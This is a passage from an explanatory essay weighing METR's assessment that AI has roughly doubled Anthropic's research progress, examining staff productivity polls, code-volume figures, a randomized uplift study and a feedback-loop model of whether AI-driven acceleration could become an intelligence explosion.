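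Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might owe its high scores to an unusually large training run. If so, the jump could be temporary, and progress could slow again as computing power returned to its trend. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal tests. METR's assessment, made with access to the company's computing records, is evidence against the first explanation, at least for the year as a whole, but it can't fully rule out tuning.

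A harder objection is that AI companies are spending more on everything. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Companies can spend this money on staff, data, and computing power for experiments and AI agents, and METR's finding about training doesn't rule out any of these.

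The effects of spending and AI assistance are also hard to separate, because the agents that help researchers run on chips that cost money. If Anthropic's researchers get more done because each can now run a hundred agents, both AI and the spending on chips caused the speed-up. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without the additional chips.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

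The published case is therefore weaker than the one METR saw, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest. There is some reason to trust that judgement, since according to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic had more obvious reasons to welcome a finding of rapid progress, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

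In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

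METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Whether the speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1 matters a great deal for safety policy, but a factor of 2 has no special importance for the returns on intelligence.

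### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the test scores suggest. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that multiple for Claude Mythos 5.

If staff really were 12 times as productive and progress only doubled, progress would have risen as roughly the 0.28 power of productivity, because

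12^0.28 ≈ 2

This calculation relies only on self-reports, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered quickly, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

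The two figures also cover different periods. Employees gave the 12-fold estimate for the newest model in October, while the doubling describes a year in which they mostly used weaker models. If their productivity gain over that year was sixfold, the power would be 0.39, and if it was fourfold, the power would be 0.5. Some progress also comes from computing power rather than the staff's work. If software progress alone became 3.2 times as fast, a 12-fold gain in productivity would imply a power of 0.46.

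A low power doesn't necessarily mean that the staff are exaggerating, because a shortage of computers for experiments would also produce one. The table uses two versions of the earlier formula for research effort, with computing power held fixed. The first gives labour a weight of one-third and sets σ to 1. The second gives labour and computing power equal weight and sets σ to 0.5.

| Gain in staff productivity | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
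|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

At a fourfold gain, the two versions give almost the same answer, and at a 12-fold gain the difference is well within METR's uncertainty. But their predictions for further gains are very different. If σ is 1, each further tenfold gain in productivity roughly doubles research effort. If σ is 0.5, Anthropic has already gained nearly all it can from more labour without more computers. The company's record so far doesn't show which value is closer to the truth.

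The staff are probably exaggerating as well, at least if "productive" means valuable to the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It takes the claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees had no AI but worked four times as fast. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. An engineer who uses AI to produce ten analyses in a morning may feel ten times as productive, even if nobody would have bothered with nine of them before.

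Anthropic's figures on code have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as before. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more code.

A large increase in code can still be evidence of a smaller increase in useful work. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

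How much extra code raises a researcher's output depends on how much coding contributes to the work and how easily it can replace the rest. Suppose coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, eight times as much code doubles the output. If σ is 0.5, the output rises only 1.4-fold, because code is a poorer substitute for choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

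METR has since tried to measure productivity without asking anyone to estimate it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

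This is better evidence than a poll because assignment was random, and a 1.8-fold gain from replacing one model with another is large. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and speeding up a script suits AI unusually well because running time gives a clear score. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, the same gain across all of a company's research would raise total research effort by about 22 percent.

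### How much of the research AI does

Another measure of AI's contribution is its share of the work. Anthropic says Claude writes over 80 percent of the code the company merges. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited. The 52-fold speed-up of training code comes from the same set of figures.

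In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The speed-up from such a change can be small. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research in this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. So if Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed, much of the gain must come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. That agrees with what employees told METR, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

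Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The figures cover a few months at one company, and the work that AI takes over last may be much harder than the work it took over first.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement, even though the company had greatly increased the share of its research computing used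 for AI coding. If he is right, OpenAI's inputs have grown much faster than its models' ability to do research.

Test scores and company ratings are less reliable because AI companies choose them or train for them. In an August note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR instead looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. It's harder to train a model to raise the number of discoveries. But a count gives a small adjustment the same weight as a new network design, and a rise in mathematical discoveries might be weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

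### Why one acceleration does not show that r exceeds 1

If METR is right that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, the feedback from better AI to faster research must be fairly strong. It could still be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

In the basic model, AI does all the research, so there is no progress without feedback. At a real company, research effort also grows because the company hires people and buys chips. Feedback then adds to growth that would have happened anyway. If staff and chips grow at a steady rate and r × s is below 1, progress eventually settles at

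old rate of progress ÷ (1 − r × s)

where r × s is the strength of the loop, and the old rate is the one without feedback. The extra progress makes research more productive, which brings a little more progress, and so on, but each round adds less than the one before.

| Strength of the loop (r × s) | Eventual rate of progress, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
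| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop with a strength of 0.5, where an explosion needs 1, is therefore enough to double the rate of progress permanently. If AI caused 80 percent of the doubling, a strength of 0.44 would be enough. Even if software progress became 3.2 times as fast, the strength could be as low as 0.69. In all these cases, progress would fade if the stock of computers stayed fixed and no new staff were added.

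A loop with a strength above 1 would also double the rate of progress before raising it further, so METR's result doesn't rule out an explosion either. But it is evidence against the lowest estimates. Naam's view that the loop must become 5 to 10 times as strong implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the rate of progress by 25 percent at most. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a strength of a little over half of what is needed, which fits METR's doubling fairly well. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both figures are very uncertain and progress may not have settled at its new rate.

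A single improvement in research tools could also speed up progress temporarily. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year, and AI doubled research effort once, after which effort went back to growing at its old rate. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, progress would be twice as fast at first, 1.3 times as fast after six months and 1.1 times as fast after a year. The speedup would fade because the company would reach the harder ideas sooner. Over the first year, progress would average about 1.4 times the old rate. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too high to fit a single improvement, which suggests that AI's contribution kept growing during the year, but the estimate that includes other companies' models is 1.4, which does fit.

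AI progress has accelerated before without running away. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The likely cause was a new training method, which AI didn't need to discover. Progress could speed up again for a similar reason, which is consistent with METR's belief that other causes mattered in late 2025.

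METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding makes a sudden stall at Anthropic less likely. But because the company expects to keep adding chips, the finding is much weaker evidence about how far the same researchers and models could get with the chips they already have.

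Tracking the rate of progress for longer would give better evidence. If it levelled off at about twice the old rate while staff and chips kept growing as before, the strength of the loop would probably be near 0.5. If it kept rising for several years without faster growth in staff, chips or spending on data, a strength above 1 would become much more plausible.
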